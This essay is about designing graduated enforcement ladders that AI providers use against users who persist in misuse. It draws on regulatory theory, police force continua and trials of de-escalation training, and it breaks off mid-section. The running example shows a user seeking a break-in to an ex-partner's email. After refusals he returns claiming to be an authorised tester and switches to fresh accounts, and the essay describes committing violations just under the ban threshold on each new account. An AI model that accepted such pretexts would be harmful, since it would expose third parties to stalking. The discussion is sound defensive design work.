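# Graduated response ladders for AI agents facing adversarial users

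## What a response ladder is and why policing is a useful comparison

A graduated response ladder is an ordered set of responses to misuse, with rules for moving between them. Companies that run AI agents use these ladders on people who ask for help that the company prohibits. (An AI agent is a language model that can take actions such as browsing the web, running code and sending email.) The lowest steps are a clarifying question or a refusal, the middle steps are warnings and temporary suspensions, and the highest are closing the account and reporting the user to the police. The idea is older than AI. Business regulators, police forces and villages that share an irrigation canal have all used some version of it, and much of the evidence about ladders comes from them.

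### One user over eight days

Suppose that on a Monday a man asks an agent to get into his former girlfriend's email account and copy her messages. The agent refuses and explains why. He then says the account is his own and he has lost the password. The agent points him to the email company's recovery page but does nothing more. He swears at it, asks for something smaller that would serve the same purpose, is refused again and closes the window. On Tuesday he opens a new conversation. He is polite now and says he is a security tester whose client has agreed to a test of this one mailbox. The following Monday, someone asks about the same mailbox from an account opened the day before under another name.

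On the first evening the agent has the whole conversation to go on, so it can read each new request in light of the earlier ones. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, allows the model to stay wary for the rest of a conversation once a person has shown an intent to harm, even if the person then claims to have been joking. By Tuesday, unless the product carries memory between conversations, the agent no longer has that context. It has a courteous message from a stranger with a plausible job, and usually no way to check the story.

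The provider, meaning the company that runs the model and controls the accounts, can find Monday's refusals and Tuesday's request under one account. It may also have flags from a classifier, a model that scores requests for signs of prohibited use. It may not be able to link the second account to the first. Until an employee opens the conversations, the provider has only scores and counts, which are weak evidence of what the man wants. Anthropic describes a similar division of labour, in which the company can observe patterns that aren't visible in any single conversation, and Claude need not act as the last line of defence because there are other safeguards.

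The man's conduct is an example of persistent misuse, which means repeated attempts by one person to get prohibited help, in one conversation or across many. Refusing each attempt leaves him free to make another. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes the related point that content filters and refusals work best against a single harmful request, and much less well when the harm builds up over a long sequence of actions.

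The simplest design is a fixed ladder, in which the provider moves up one step after a set number of violations, the same for every user. The first violation might bring a warning, the second a week's suspension and the third a closed account. OpenAI's treatment of requests for child sexual abuse material has a similar outline. EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* (2026) lists a warning, a possible temporary suspension, and permanent removal for repeat violators. A fixed ladder is predictable and takes little work to run. In the invented case, though, someone has to decide whether Monday evening counts as three violations or one, and the new account starts again at zero.

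### The mistaken, the angry and the strategic

The mistaken user does not know the rule, or words an innocent request in a way that makes it look prohibited. A person locked out of his own mailbox could have sent the man's second message word for word. For such cases, Anthropic suggests imagining that 1,000 different people sent the same message and treating the reply as a policy for all of them. If they ask which household chemicals give off a dangerous gas when combined, most are curious or want to stay safe, and a suspicious reply insults them while barely hindering the few who mean harm. But some requests are dangerous enough that the model should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer.

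An angry or distressed user who swears, repeats himself and insults the machine may want nothing prohibited, so anger is poor evidence of misuse. Even a rule against abuse needs to leave room for anger. In October 2026, Anthropic changed its usage policy to ban "sustained and needless" abuse or cruelty, as quoted in TechSpot's *Being mean to AI could get you banned*. Frustration, criticism and testing remain allowed, according to Tech Times' *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026).

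For such conduct, Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships*, propose that the agent itself respond in grades. It can distance itself with a cooler, less engaged tone, discourage the user with corrective feedback, or disengage by refusing. They propose that it start mildly and escalate only in response to a pattern or a clear violation, and they note that a frustrated user may need more patience in one setting and a neutral or corrective tone in another. They justify this morally, by a commitment to proportion. They acknowledge that their case is not empirical and that work is still needed to find out when such responses are appropriate.

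The strategic user learns how the ladder works and chooses his actions to get the most from it before the provider stops him. The man may simply have been upset on Monday, but on Tuesday he is at his most courteous and probably his most calculating, so the three names describe conduct at a given moment better than they describe people. The distinction matters because the same response affects each kind of user differently. Explaining the rule satisfies the mistaken user and may calm the angry one, but it also teaches the strategic user how far he can go before the provider responds.

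### The case for starting mildly

An agent that receives Tuesday's message cannot tell which of these people wrote it. Regulators have long had the same difficulty with firms, and the best-known answer is what Ayres and Braithwaite called the enforcement pyramid in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). In their example, which would suit workplace safety or nursing homes, the agency begins with persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes civil fines, then prosecutes, then closes the plant or suspends its licence for a time, and finally revokes the licence permanently. It is drawn as a pyramid because the size of each layer represents its share of enforcement, and most enforcement happens at the bottom. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* uses the term "sanction ladders" for the same thing.

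One argument for trying persuasion first is that it is much cheaper than punishment. A mining inspectorate that punishes first will spend more of its time in court than in mines. Persuasion also helps preserve good will. Braithwaite interviewed managers of mines, drug companies and nursing homes, and found many who complied because they thought it right and who resented inspectors who assumed the worst of them. Friendly inspectors also learned more, since staff would take them aside and show them where the problems were. A clarifying question from an AI agent has some of the same value, because the answer may settle whether the request was innocent.

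A response ladder also makes enforcement more credible. An agency whose only power is to take a television station off the air will rarely use it, and the station's owners know this. A provider that could only close accounts would have the same problem, because it would have to either close the account of a nurse who asked an awkward question about overdoses or take no action in most cases.

Ayres and Braithwaite thought some firms would exploit a regulator that relied on persuasion alone. They recommended tit-for-tat, a strategy from game theory in which a player cooperates until the other side cheats, retaliates when it does, and forgives once it returns to compliance. They also drew on a finding by the political scientists Langbein and Kerwin that a rational firm will often delay complying if it loses nothing by waiting. Penalties that rise with each delay remove the advantage of waiting.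 The same reasoning applies to the man and the mailbox, since he has little reason to stop if his tenth attempt has no worse consequences than his first.

Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate of how many people would exploit leniency, made by Chester Bowles, who worked on price control in the United States during the Second World War. He reckoned that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would obey as long as the threat to punish the dishonest 5 percent was credible. These proportions are one administrator's impression and aren't evidence about the users of an AI agent. But an agent's users may also include a large middle group whose behaviour depends on what they think happens to cheats.

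Ayres and Braithwaite also argued that a tougher top step means more of the activity happens at the cooperative base. The evidence for this was weaker. A study of 96 Australian regulators had found a cluster that had enormous powers but almost never used them, but the data could not show whether those agencies achieved more than the others. In *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite still holds that the visible capacity to escalate motivates cooperation at the lower steps, and he still presumes that milder strategies should be tried until they fail.

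The political scientist Elinor Ostrom arrived at graduated sanctions from another direction. She compared communities that had managed a shared fishery, forest or irrigation system for generations with others that had failed, and looked for what the survivors had in common. Graduated sanctions were one of her eight design principles, and in Ostrom (2008), *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions*, she admits that the finding puzzled her. She had spent 15 years on research into policing, where the economics of crime taught that a penalty deters when

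p × s > b,

with *p* the chance of getting caught, *s* the cost of the penalty and *b* the gain from breaking the rule. In many of her communities the first penalty was far too small to satisfy this.

She argued that the first sanction works mainly as information. Someone who took too much water, perhaps by mistake or in a bad year, learns that a neighbour noticed. He can infer that the neighbours would notice other people too, which matters to anyone willing to keep the rules as long as others do. He also learns that they still trust him and want only a token penalty. If nobody had reacted, cooperation might have begun to break down.

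Later case studies mostly supported Ostrom's design principles. Of 33 papers that the graduate student Michael Cox coded, 24 supported the principles moderately or strongly and one strongly challenged them. Those results cover the principles as a group, so they don't test graduated sanctions separately. The principles also depend on one another. Ostrom found mild penalties in places with clear membership, rules that members had helped to write, and monitors who answered to them. An AI company's customers are strangers to one another and accept terms that the company wrote. A first warning can still show them that somebody has noticed, but it lacks the community support that mild penalties had in the places Ostrom studied.

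### What policing adds

Like AI agents, police officers deal with strangers, some of them hostile. An officer has to judge a person's intent within minutes, from partial evidence, while the person may be lying, and a mistake in either direction does harm. An officer on the street also relates to the department and its files roughly as an AI agent relates to its provider. Police departments have written down their steps. American law holds officers to a broad standard of "objective reasonableness", and *Examining Less Lethal Force Policy and the Force Continuum* (2013) describes how departments turn that standard into working policy, often through a force continuum, which ranks kinds of force and matches them to levels of resistance. Most usefully for someone designing a ladder, researchers have studied what happened when departments changed their rules and training, sometimes with controlled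 trials. AI enforcement is too new to have much of a record like that.

The comparison with policing is weakest on danger. An officer may use force to protect himself or a bystander, and he cannot always walk away. An agent faces no physical danger and can refuse at little risk to itself, so it lacks an officer's reason to escalate in self-defence. Anthropic notes that Claude can always refuse without violating the absolute prohibitions the company places on it. But refusing can harm other people. Anthropic counts excessive caution as a real harm and warns that abandoning a task halfway can leave matters worse than finishing it or never starting. That warning applies to any agent that is already moving files or sending messages when it begins to have doubts.

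Braithwaite (2014), in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, argued that the claims of his own theory of responsive regulation are false in some important settings where the top step of the ladder is violent. Results from policing may therefore understate what a ladder can do when its highest ordinary step is closing an account. Referrals, in which a provider reports a user to the police or another authority, are an exception because they can lead to an armed police response.

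Policing and AI agents also differ in scale. An officer who misreads a situation harms the people in front of him, whereas an agent brings much the same dispositions to millions of users at once. Anthropic notes that an agent's errors can repeat across conversations and become harder to correct. If a provider handles ten million conversations a day and its classifier wrongly flags one in every thousand, 10,000 legitimate users a day get whatever response the ladder prescribes. The severity of the lowest steps therefore matters a great deal, because most of the people who face them may have done nothing wrong.

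Banned users can escape their records more easily than drivers whom the police have stopped repeatedly, because a banned user can open another account. In the inequality above, *s* then falls to roughly the effort and expense of replacing the old account. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) addresses a similar problem when it adapts Ostrom's sanctions to AI agents that break the rules of a shared knowledge base. An agent that keeps no memory learns nothing from a warning, so the proposed ladder is meant to contain offenders as well as deter them. Limiting how often they can contribute and suspending their privileges reduce the damage whether or not they have learned anything. A provider can use the same approach against a person who deliberately discards his history, provided it contains him before he gets what he wants.

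Users can also test the same rule repeatedly, whereas a driver can't repeat a traffic stop to find out what the officer will tolerate. Ayres and Braithwaite thought this kind of uncertainty helped the regulator, because even a large company with good lawyers would struggle to work out which sanctions it would really face, so the agency could bluff. A strategic user of an AI agent can learn what the sanctions are by triggering them on an account he doesn't mind losing. If the ladder is fixed and the third violation closes an account, he can then commit two violations on each new account and stop. On the example ladder above, the provider's records will show separate users who each received a warning, then a week's suspension, and committed no further violations.

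## How police force continua worked and where they went wrong

The force continuum began as a teaching aid. Police Magazine's *Should Your Agency Resurrect the Use-of-Force Continuum?*, by the lawyer and former officer Eric Daigle, traces it to the mid-1970s, when Professor Gregory Connor drew one for American police trainers. The Los Angeles police published a "Force Continuum Barometer" in 1978, and the trainer Kevin Parsons published a "Confrontational Continuum" in 1980. Parsons explained that the usual defensive-tactics class taught officers how to use force, while his diagram covered when to use it. Courts then gave little guidance on when force was appropriate. Departments later added such diagrams to their written policies, and trainers kept redesigning them until there were more than 50 models.

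### From presence to deadly force

The usual design is linear. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, publishes a standard example, and slides from the City of Richmond, Virginia (2019) define the levels in nearly the same words. At the lowest level the officer is simply present, professional and unthreatening, since the sight of a police officer may be enough to calm things down. Next he speaks, starting with calm requests, such as asking to see a driver's licence, and moving to shorter, louder commands if the driver ignores him. Then he uses physical force without weapons, first "soft" techniques such as grabs, holds and joint locks, and then "hard" ones, meaning punches and kicks. Above these come less-lethal weapons such as batons, pepper spray and Tasers. Deadly force, usually a gun, is at the top.

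Most continua also rank the person's resistance, from full compliance, through verbal refusal, passivity and pulling away, to an attack that could kill. The officer judges how much the person is resisting, and the policy gives the range of force the officer may use. If a driver refuses to get out of his car but merely sits there, the officer may take his arm. If the driver gets out swinging his fists, many continua allow a baton or a Taser. If he then gives up, the officer should go back to using only words. In the National Institute of Justice's description, an officer may move from one part of the continuum to another within seconds.

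A single line of levels seems to imply that officers should try weaker force first, even where it will plainly fail, so trainers tried several other designs. Branching versions, also called modified linear, sort resistance into a few levels and list several responses under each, with room to go up or down. A matrix sets kinds of resistance against kinds of force and marks the permitted combinations. A wheel puts the officer or the situation at the centre and arranges the options around it in no set order. The perceptual continuum starts from the officer's reading of the situation, and trainers used it to help officers judge a person's intentions more quickly and accurately.

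Changing the diagram did not always change the rule. Colorado Springs adopted a wheel, with deadly force right beside soft holds, so that its officers would stop thinking of force as a ladder. But the policy's text still listed resistance in ascending order and matched force to it.

The legal standard of objective reasonableness, which the Supreme Court set in *Graham v. Connor* (1989), has no levels. Courts consider all the circumstances as a reasonable officer on the scene would have seen them, without hindsight. Police1's *Use of force*, by the retired San Jose sergeant Ed Flosi, lists the main factors as the severity of the crime, the threat the person poses and their level of resistance. Most continua were built around resistance, so they covered that factor well and the other two only indirectly.

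### Disagreement over the order

The criminologists William Terrill and Eugene Paoline surveyed police departments nationally about their written force policies and reported the results in *Examining Less Lethal Force Policy and the Force Continuum*. The research team wrote to 1,083 agencies in 2006 and 2007, and 662 replied. Large departments replied far more often than small ones, so the results describe mid-sized and large forces best. More than 80 percent of the agencies that replied used a continuum. Of those, nearly three-quarters used a linear design, about a tenth used a matrix, and about a tenth used a wheel.

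The 476 departments that described their levels of force in enough detail used 123 different progressions, or 59 after merging levels that repeated the same kind of force. They disagreed most about where to place pepper spray and Tasers. For each weapon, the table covers departments that put it on the same level as some other kind of force.

| Level shared with | Pepper spray (360 departments) | Taser or similar (244 departments) |
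|---|---|---|
| Soft hands | 3% | 1% |
| Pressure-point holds | 31% | 13% |
| Punches and kicks | 29% | 25% |
| Batons and other impact weapons | 35% | 59% |
| Deadly force | 2% | 2% |

The same burst of pepper spray could therefore count as mild in one city and severe in the next. Departments differed just as much over what force each kind of resistance justified. Among those that specified a pairing, only a fifth used the most common one. No department had evidence that its arrangement worked better than the others.

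If the levels describe real differences in severity, officers' behaviour should reflect them to some extent. Mourtgos, Adams and Baty (2022), in *Challenging the Ordinality of Police Use-of-Force Policy*, tested this with every non-lethal use of force that one large city department recorded in 2018, more than 700 incidents. They used categorical regression with optimal scaling, which estimated a score for each kind of force from the resistance officers had met when they used it. An ordinary analysis might instead number the levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, which assumes that the order is right and the gaps are equal.

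Resistance explained much of the variation in the force officers used, so the continuum was not arbitrary. But pepper spray scored below physical force such as pushing and punching, contrary to the department's ranking, and physical force, batons and Tasers scored almost the same. In an essay for a London School of Economics blog, Mourtgos, Adams and Baty conclude that departments should give up the continuum and judge force by legal principles.

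Their evidence better supports a narrower conclusion. The scores show when officers in one city chose each tool, not how much pain or injury it caused, so they can't establish that a shove and a Taser do equal harm. They also give no reason to change the two ends of the continuum, since the study covered no shootings. Among the surveyed departments whose continua did not give spray or Tasers a separate level, about 98 percent kept deadly force apart from everything else. A department that accepted the findings could merge or reorder its middle levels and still keep a continuum.

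Ranking physical force below less-lethal tools was associated with more injuries to officers and fewer to suspects. There may be no single correct order, because the option that is milder for the suspect can be more dangerous for the officer.

Errors in the ranking also carry over into any score built on it. The researchers Alpert and Dunham devised a "force factor", which Police Chief Magazine's *Toward a Threat Analysis Model (TAM) of Force* (2019) describes as a simple subtraction:

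force factor = level of force − level of resistance.

A score of zero means the officer's level of force matched the suspect's level of resistance, and a department may tolerate a difference of one either way. Suppose an officer uses a Taser, ranked 4, on a man whose resistance ranks 3. The score is +1, so the department doesn't review the incident. If the department later ranks the Taser 5, an identical incident scores +2 and may be reviewed. Alpert and Dunham never meant the score to determine whether force was excessive, and the fact that it changes with the numbering is a good reason not to use it that way.

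### Resistance and threat

Another objection is that resistance is the wrong basis for a continuum, or at least an incomplete one. In *Re-examining the Use of Force Continuum*, McLean, Alikhan and Alpert (2023) asked officers about an encounter they had watched on video. The researchers argue on conceptual and empirical grounds that resistance alone is not enough to determine whether force is necessary or how much to use. They would have officers assess threat, and use force only on someone who has the ability, opportunity and intent to harm another person.

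Their example is a crowd of protesters backing away while officers soak them with pepper spray. The protesters are resisting an order, which is enough to allow the spray under some continua. If no protester has the ability, opportunity and intent to hurt anyone, the threat test rules it out. The reverse can also happen, because a person may obey every instruction while preparing to attack.

McLean and his co-authors also point out that people watching the same incident disagree about how much resistance they saw, and that an officer's age, gender and attitudes affect decisions about force. This is a fair criticism of continua, but it also applies to their own proposal that officers judge threat. Although threat is a better thing to judge than resistance, it is no easier to observe. Anyone can see a person pull an arm away, but officers have to infer intent.

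### Rigidity

Critics call the ladder rigid because it requires officers to try steps that will not work before they reach the one that will. An officer facing a man with a raised bat would be foolish to begin with a wrist lock. According to Police1, the courts have been clear that officers need not try lesser alternatives before using reasonable force.

Written policies seldom required this either. In the national survey, 336 departments tied levels of force to levels of resistance, and all of them had some clause that exempted officers from going through the levels in order. Charlotte-Mecklenburg's policy described its model as "not designed to be a step by step progression". According to Police Chief Magazine, the Federal Law Enforcement Training Center's continuum was drawn in a line, although its designers never meant officers to follow it step by step.

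So the rigidity was more a fault of the diagram than of the rules that came with it. That may be a weak defence, because an officer under pressure could well remember the staircase and forget the sentence allowing him to skip steps. This is a guess, though, and none of the studies described here counted how often officers wasted time on a level that was bound to fail.

Flosi makes a stronger case with the baton. An officer can hold it across his chest and gently steer a protester to the pavement, strike a fighting man on the forearm, or hit someone on the head, which is deadly force. The baton belongs at three levels depending on how he uses it, but a policy that ranks tools has to choose one. The findings on pepper spray and on perceived threat also suggest that a fixed pairing of resistance with tools leaves out things that matter. These data give the charge some support, though they concern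 the ranking and not the delay that critics usually describe.

### Escalation bias

Critics also say that a ladder makes the next step up look like the natural one. Daigle writes that officers who try to follow the stair-steps, instead of thinking through a decision, may end up using more force. He refers to years of research, training and instruction but gives no figures. Police Chief Magazine gives the example of a suicidal person holding a weapon. Some continua would treat the weapon alone as aggravated resistance and point the officer towards deadly force, when the better course is to talk. The Police Executive Research Forum (PERF) uses a similar case, in which someone tries to provoke an officer into shooting him.

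These cases show that a continuum can guide officers badly, but the best available comparison is inconclusive about whether continua make officers use more force overall. Terrill and Paoline's project gathered two years of records from eight cities with different policies. If linear designs led officers to use more force, Colorado Springs, which used a wheel, should have done well and the cities with linear designs badly. Colorado Springs did have the least force relative to its workload, but it also had the highest rate of complaints and the third-highest injuries to citizens. Columbus, whose policy listed eight levels of force in order, used the least force relative to the resistance its officers met, and had the fewest injured officers and the second-fewest injured citizens. Fort Wayne and Portland also had linear designs and did poorly on both measures of force.

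Eight cities are far too few to separate the effect of a diagram from the other differences between cities such as Columbus and Portland. Still, a strong bias towards escalation should have produced a clearer effect than this.

Observations of officers at work are similarly mixed. Terrill found that officers in Indianapolis and St. Petersburg usually gave people who resisted several chances to comply. Officers were more likely to exceed the level of resistance with people who were not resisting at all, which is hard to blame on a ladder that ties force to resistance. He also found that force used early in an encounter led to more force later. Alpert and Dunham, using Miami-Dade records, concluded that early force seemed to reduce the number of incidents overall, but that officers had little chance to de-escalate once an exchange of force had begun.

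When researchers asked patrol officers to ignore their departments' rules and say what force they thought appropriate, most chose rather conservative levels that rose gradually with resistance. Many officers seem to think in terms of a graduated response regardless of the rules. The evidence for escalation bias is therefore mainly trainers' observations and well-chosen examples. The bias is plausible and easy for a designer to guard against, but nobody has shown how large it is.

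### Restrictive rules and less force

Research on police shootings supports having written rules on the use of force. *Reassessing Police De-escalation Training* (Engel and Cherkauskas, 2026) reviews work going back to James Fyfe's studies of 1979 and 1982, which linked changes in policy to large changes in how often police used force. A review of the research available by the early 1990s found that restrictive policies generally went with substantially fewer police shootings, and that a larger share of the remaining shootings were responses to serious threats. Officers were no less safe, and there was no sign of more crime or less enforcement.

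Later research extended this to milder force. Departments that set a higher threshold for Tasers and pepper spray used them less, and departments that made officers file a report whenever they drew or pointed a gun had fewer shootings. *Police Use of Less Lethal Force* (Terrill and Paoline, 2017) compared 3,340 incidents in three agencies whose policies differed in strictness. Officers under the most restrictive policy used force less readily than officers in the other two agencies.

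Most of this evidence is correlational. Three agencies can differ in leadership, training and local crime as well as in their rules, and a chief who wants less force will probably tighten the policy and push for restraint in other ways at the same time. But the evidence covers several decades and several kinds of force, and its findings are consistent, so it is much stronger than the evidence for either criticism of the continuum.

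A continuum's shape also doesn't determine how strict it is. Albuquerque and Charlotte-Mecklenburg both had linear continua, but Albuquerque let officers use a Taser on someone who was only refusing verbally, while Charlotte-Mecklenburg required resistance beyond defensive acts such as pulling away. Campaigners overlooked this in 2020, when the #8cantwait movement asked every police department to adopt a continuum. McLean and colleagues observe that many departments already had one, and that it permitted some of the incidents the protesters objected to.

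### What replaced the continuum

The San Jose police were among the first large departments to give up the continuum, in 2000. The FBI followed in 2002, the Federal Law Enforcement Training Center in 2005 and the Los Angeles police in 2009. According to Police Magazine, the Justice Department stopped requiring continua in its court-supervised reform agreements in 2012.

San Jose replaced its continuum with a force-options policy, which lists the available kinds of force without ranking them and lets the officer choose whichever is reasonable in the circumstances. Flosi, who taught the policy, has trainees imagine a pair of scales. One pan holds the severity of the crime, the threat and the resistance, each with its own weight. The other holds the force, weighted by how intrusive it is and how likely it is to injure when used as the officer intends. The pans should roughly balance. Trainees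 then act out a scenario and must justify what they did.

This deals with the baton, but it leaves more to the officer's judgement and relies on constitutional rules to guide it. *Police Use of Force Policies Across America* (Sutton and Dahir, 2025), written for Stanford's Center for Racial Justice, reviews work by Michael Smith, who concluded that those rules are too vague to give police meaningful guidance. A department that drops its continuum and simply repeats the rules gains flexibility but may end up with a less useful policy.

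Some departments kept more of the old model than they admitted. Police Chief Magazine found force-options models remarkably similar to the continuum, and sometimes identical except that they weren't drawn as a straight line. Chicago's kept the familiar categories of passive resister, active resister and assailant. The magazine preferred two foreign models. Under New Zealand's, officers ask whether they need to intervene at all and who would be at risk if they did. Queensland's lists moving to a better position and containing the situation as options alongside force, so an officer looking at the model sees ways of using less force as well as more.

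The Critical Decision-Making Model, which PERF included in its guiding principles on force in 2016, replaces the ranking with a procedure. The officer

1. collects information,
2. assesses the situation, the threats and the risks,
3. considers his legal powers and the department's policy,
4. identifies the options and chooses the best one,
5. acts, reviews the result and reassesses.

If the problem remains, the officer repeats the cycle. PERF examined the National Decision Model, which British police use for incidents large and small, and an older cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that a US Air Force colonel developed for combat. The lesson plan in PERF's *Critical Decision-Making Model* (2018) allots 90 minutes to two hours of class for patrol officers. It focuses on encounters with people who have no firearm and may be in a mental health crisis, when officers often have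 time to repeat the cycle. The class is part of a de-escalation course, and trials of such courses are better evidence of whether the approach works than the reasoning behind it.

Stanford's reports show how much written policy has changed since. Sutton and Dahir examined policies from the 100 largest American cities, collected through 2023. Of these cities, 48 percent had some version of a rule that force must be necessary, which is stricter than the constitutional test of reasonableness. De-escalation was required before force in 79 percent, and 54 percent made deadly force a last resort. Sutton and Dahir could compare 89 of the cities with their policies from 2015 and 2016, when only 31 percent required de-escalation first. They did not count continua, so their figures don't show how many large cities still use one.

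Sutton (2026), in *Raising the Standard for Using Force*, argues from these results that the constitutional test should be a minimum standard. He proposes that officers first try non-force options and give a verbal warning, then use only the minimum force needed for a lawful purpose. The force would have to be proportionate as well as necessary, judged on all the circumstances. Opponents reply that stricter rules will make officers hesitate and get hurt. Sutton answers that most large departments already have such rules, which shows that departments can adopt them but is little evidence about safety. The older finding that restrictive shooting policies did not endanger officers is a better answer, though a limited one. Sutton and Dahir ask for more research on whether the newer policies reduce deaths and injuries.

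Sutton's principles are in graduated order, with words before force and minimum force before more. Even the reformers who rejected the staircase still preferred to start mildly, but they dropped the assumptions that everyone has to start at the bottom and that the next response is always one step up.

### Lessons for a response ladder

The designer of a response ladder for an AI agent can keep that preference too, as long as the agent and its provider start at the step that fits the situation. If a user asks for help with a planned murder, a serious response should not have to wait for two warnings. The same principle protects users with legitimate questions, since a nurse's third awkward question about overdoses is no worse than her first merely because it is the third.

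Choosing the right step means assessing threat separately from resistance. A fixed ladder that counts refused requests measures resistance. In the case of the man and his former girlfriend's mailbox, resistance was highest on Monday evening and had almost vanished by Tuesday. Threat depends on ability, opportunity and intent, and none of these had lessened when he became courteous. He had named a real mailbox and said on Monday that he wanted to copy its contents, and an agent that could browse the web and run code might have supplied the ability he lacked.

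The second lesson is to reassess after each step. A clarifying question is only worth asking if the answer can lead the agent to escalate or de-escalate. In Stanford's sample, 56 percent of cities require officers to reduce force as resistance falls. A ladder for AI agents needs a similar rule, or every misunderstanding will leave a user permanently closer to suspension.

Reassessment should still take earlier events into account. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected judging a police shooting only by the moment of danger, in that case the last two seconds, when the officer was clinging to a moving car. Courts must also consider relevant earlier events. For a provider, this supports reading Tuesday's request together with Monday's and looking at what the agent did. The officer in *Barnes* had jumped onto the car himself, and an agent that accuses an innocent user of planning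 a crime may likewise have caused some of the hostility that later appears in the user's record.

Finally, a provider should rank its steps by measured effect. Police departments mostly ranked theirs by assumption. Petersen, Koper and colleagues (2024) note in *Less-Lethal Weapons and Civilian Injury in Police Use of Force Encounters* that there is little consensus on which less-lethal weapons best reduce the risk of injury, decades after departments began ranking them. A provider can record the effects of each step much more easily than a police department can. It may find that a week's suspension has little effect on someone with a spare account but stops a small clinic from working. It has to measure the effect on each group separately, as with injuries to officers and suspects, and if two steps have the same effect on both groups, it needs only one of them.

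## What de-escalation training changed and what it did not

De-escalation training teaches officers what to try before force and how to gain time to try it. The best-studied course is PERF's Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT), which includes the decision cycle described above and has been adopted by hundreds of American agencies. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department catalogue of evaluated programmes, officers learn to recognise a person in crisis, listen in order to understand, and, when it is safe, take a "tactical pause" to settle on a plan. They also learn to keep their distance from the person, which gives them time to react.

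Suppose a man is shouting and waving a knife in an empty car park. An officer trained in de-escalation might stay behind his car, ask the man's name, call for help and reassess as the man answers. An officer without the training might walk up and order him to drop the knife. The training does not tell officers to avoid force when it is appropriate.

### Many definitions and little evidence

Police have no agreed definition of de-escalation. Engel and Cherkauskas collected a dozen from laws, professional bodies and researchers. Some describe a result, such as an encounter that ends peacefully, while others describe techniques or combine the two. The Department of Homeland Security's definition covers encounters that end with less force as well as those that end with none. The police in Tempe, Arizona, listed appropriate force among the techniques. Some courses avoid the word "de-escalation"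 because many officers take it to mean hesitation or retreat.

With definitions this loose, a record that an officer tried to de-escalate is weak evidence of anything. In Oklahoma City, supervisors recorded some form of de-escalation in nearly 90 percent of more than 1,300 use-of-force incidents. Counting uses of force and injuries is a better test, but for a long time nobody had applied it to police courses. *Does de-escalation training work?* (Engel, McManus and Herold, 2020) found 64 evaluations of de-escalation training across professions. Most came from nursing and psychiatry, almost all had weak designs, and none involved law enforcement.

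By March 2026, Engel and Cherkauskas could find eight studies with reasonably strong designs that measured officers' behaviour in the field, six of them randomised trials.

### Louisville and the stepped-wedge trial

A police department can't easily give a course to half its officers and permanently withhold it from the rest. Trained officers may also work alongside untrained ones, which contaminates the comparison between them, as Engel explained in an interview with PERF.

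A stepped-wedge trial reduces both problems. Researchers divide the department into groups, usually by area, and the department trains every group, one at a time in random order. Groups still waiting for the course serve as a comparison for those that have taken it. If use of force falls in each area only after that area's training, a citywide change such as a drop in crime is an unlikely cause.

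Engel, Corsaro and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Impact of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-escalation Training*, used this design in Louisville, Kentucky. They sorted the patrol divisions into three comparable groups, and the department trained 1,049 officers between February and November 2019, over two eight-hour days each. The researchers then analysed the monthly counts from January 2018 to April 2020 with a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts of events. In simplified form, the model is

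log(expected count) = division effect + time effect + β × trained,

where *trained* is 0 before a division's course and 1 afterwards. For force, β came out at −0.329. Since e^−0.329 is about 0.72, the number of people on whom officers used force was 28.1 percent lower after training than the model would otherwise expect. Injuries to citizens were 26.3 percent lower and injuries to officers 36 percent lower.

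These estimates are imprecise. Some divisions recorded only one or two uses of force a month, and the standard error on the main result is compatible with a true fall of about 8 to 44 percent. The estimate for officer injuries is just short of statistical significance on the usual two-sided test. With three groups, there were only six possible training orders, so an unrelated change in one group at the wrong moment could distort the result.

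Louisville also restricted traffic stops and rewrote its force policy during 2019. The statistical model accounts for changes that affected the whole city equally, but if a new rule had more effect in the divisions already trained, the difference could be mistaken for an effect of the training. Even with these weaknesses, this was the first randomised trial to find that de-escalation training reduced police use of force, and it badly needed to be repeated.

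### The Indianapolis replication

In *Evaluation of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) Training*, Engel, Corsaro and colleagues (2025) repeated the study in Indianapolis. The police department was short of officers and money, so it cut the course to one eight-hour day and dropped the role-play scenarios. It trained 1,563 officers between May 2022 and May 2023, taking its six patrol districts two at a time in random order.

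Over roughly the first year of follow-up, the number of people subjected to force was 19.6 percent lower after training, and the number injured was 25.2 percent lower. Through the end of 2024, the reductions were 18.3 and 21.8 percent. Officer injuries did not change. The average number of people subjected to force fell in every district. These estimates are more precise than Louisville's because Indianapolis recorded far more people subjected to force, about 145 a month. But the department had trained every district by May 2023, so the later months had no untrained district for comparison and are weaker evidence that the benefit lasted.

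Arrests complicate the result. They fell 15.3 percent after training, and fewer arrests mean fewer occasions for force. Force stood at 0.804 of its expected level and arrests at 0.846, so force relative to arrests fell by only

1 − (0.804 ÷ 0.846) ≈ 5 percent,

which could easily be chance. If the course led officers to make fewer arrests, the full 19.6 percent may be its effect. If arrests fell for other reasons, such as the decline in reported crime over the same years, the course may have done little to reduce force. Engel and colleagues report both figures as the ends of a range. The range for injuries runs from 11.5 to 25.2 percent, which makes that benefit more secure. In Louisville, where arrests also fell, the same calculation leaves a drop in force of about 19 percent.

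Officers' opinions of the course declined faster than its apparent effects. Right after the class, 69 percent called it useful, but four months later only 54 percent did. By then, their attitudes to force and to dealing with the public had mostly returned to where they started, although their attitudes to people in crisis were still somewhat better. About a fifth said forgetting the decision model was an obstacle to using it. Only a third of the patrol officers answered the later survey, so the percentages are rough. Still, a department that judged the course by these surveys would have reached a different conclusion from one that counted injuries.

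### Better communication without less force

These courses are meant to improve how officers communicate, and so make force less necessary. The trials in Louisville and Indianapolis counted uses of force but did not observe how officers spoke to people. *Police de-escalation training and its effects on communication* (McLean, Bussey and colleagues, 2026) measured both in Virginia Beach.

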